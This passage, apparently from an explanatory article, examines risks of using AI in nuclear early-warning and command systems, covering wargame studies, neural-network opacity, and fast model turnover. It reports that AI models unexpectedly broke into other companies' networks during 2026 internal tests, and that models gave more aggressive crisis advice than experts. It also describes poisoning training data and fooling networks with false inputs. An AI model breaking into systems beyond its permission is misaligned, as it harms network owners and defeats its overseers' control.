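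Neither study shows what leaders would do. The models did not fear death or answer to voters, and had nobody to lose. Neither study tested people in the same scenarios for comparison. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, human teams without a cyber weapon never used nuclear weapons, but that game had different rules and no live opponent. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of a US–Chinese crisis, without nuclear options, in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts.

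The studies also provide little evidence about how a leader would respond to a model's advice. A president might ignore it, or accept it because it agreed with a general. Both experiments used general-purpose models, whereas a military would add its own instructions, documents and safeguards. Developers have since released newer models, so the particular scores are already out of date.

### Where the comparison with older systems breaks down

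Engineers could usually read the rules that older warning software followed and correct them after a mistake, as Soviet programmers did after the 1983 alarm. A modern neural network, the kind of program behind most recent AI, stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers. Its developers can retrain it after a mistake, but they may not know what caused the mistake or whether the retraining fixed it. Failures in older systems could also be hard to diagnose, and nobody at NORAD managed to reproduce the one in November 1979.

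Errors by language models are also harder to recognise. Officers could dismiss the false numbers of June 1980 partly because they made no sense and differed between command posts. A language model can produce a well-written, consistent error that fits what the reader expects. If every command post used the same model, they might all receive the same plausible mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. An enemy could encourage such mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues describe how false data can fool a neural network into giving a wrong answer with high confidence, and how tampering with training data can teach it the wrong thing.

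Unlike any earlier warning technology, AI can now attack computer systems. Biddle reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests in 2026. According to Schuler, Anthropic found an Iran-linked user directing its Claude models to collect targeting information on American naval forces and research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals.

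Secretly controlling a nuclear command system would be much harder than compromising company networks or satellite terminals. But the unrealistically strong cyber weapon in Schneider and colleagues' wargame seems less far-fetched than it did in 2023. AI also helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and governments may disagree about this in a crisis.

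AI systems also change much faster than the systems they would join. American officers worked with the same family of warning satellites for decades and learned its typical errors. Developers replace a language model within months, so each new version starts with almost no track record. Private companies develop most of these models, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that their engineers generally do not understand nuclear operations and that nuclear officers do not understand advanced AI. The organization wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular independent reviews of how its systems could fail. Reviewers would have to repeat their work whenever the software changed, because their findings would apply only to the version they had examined.
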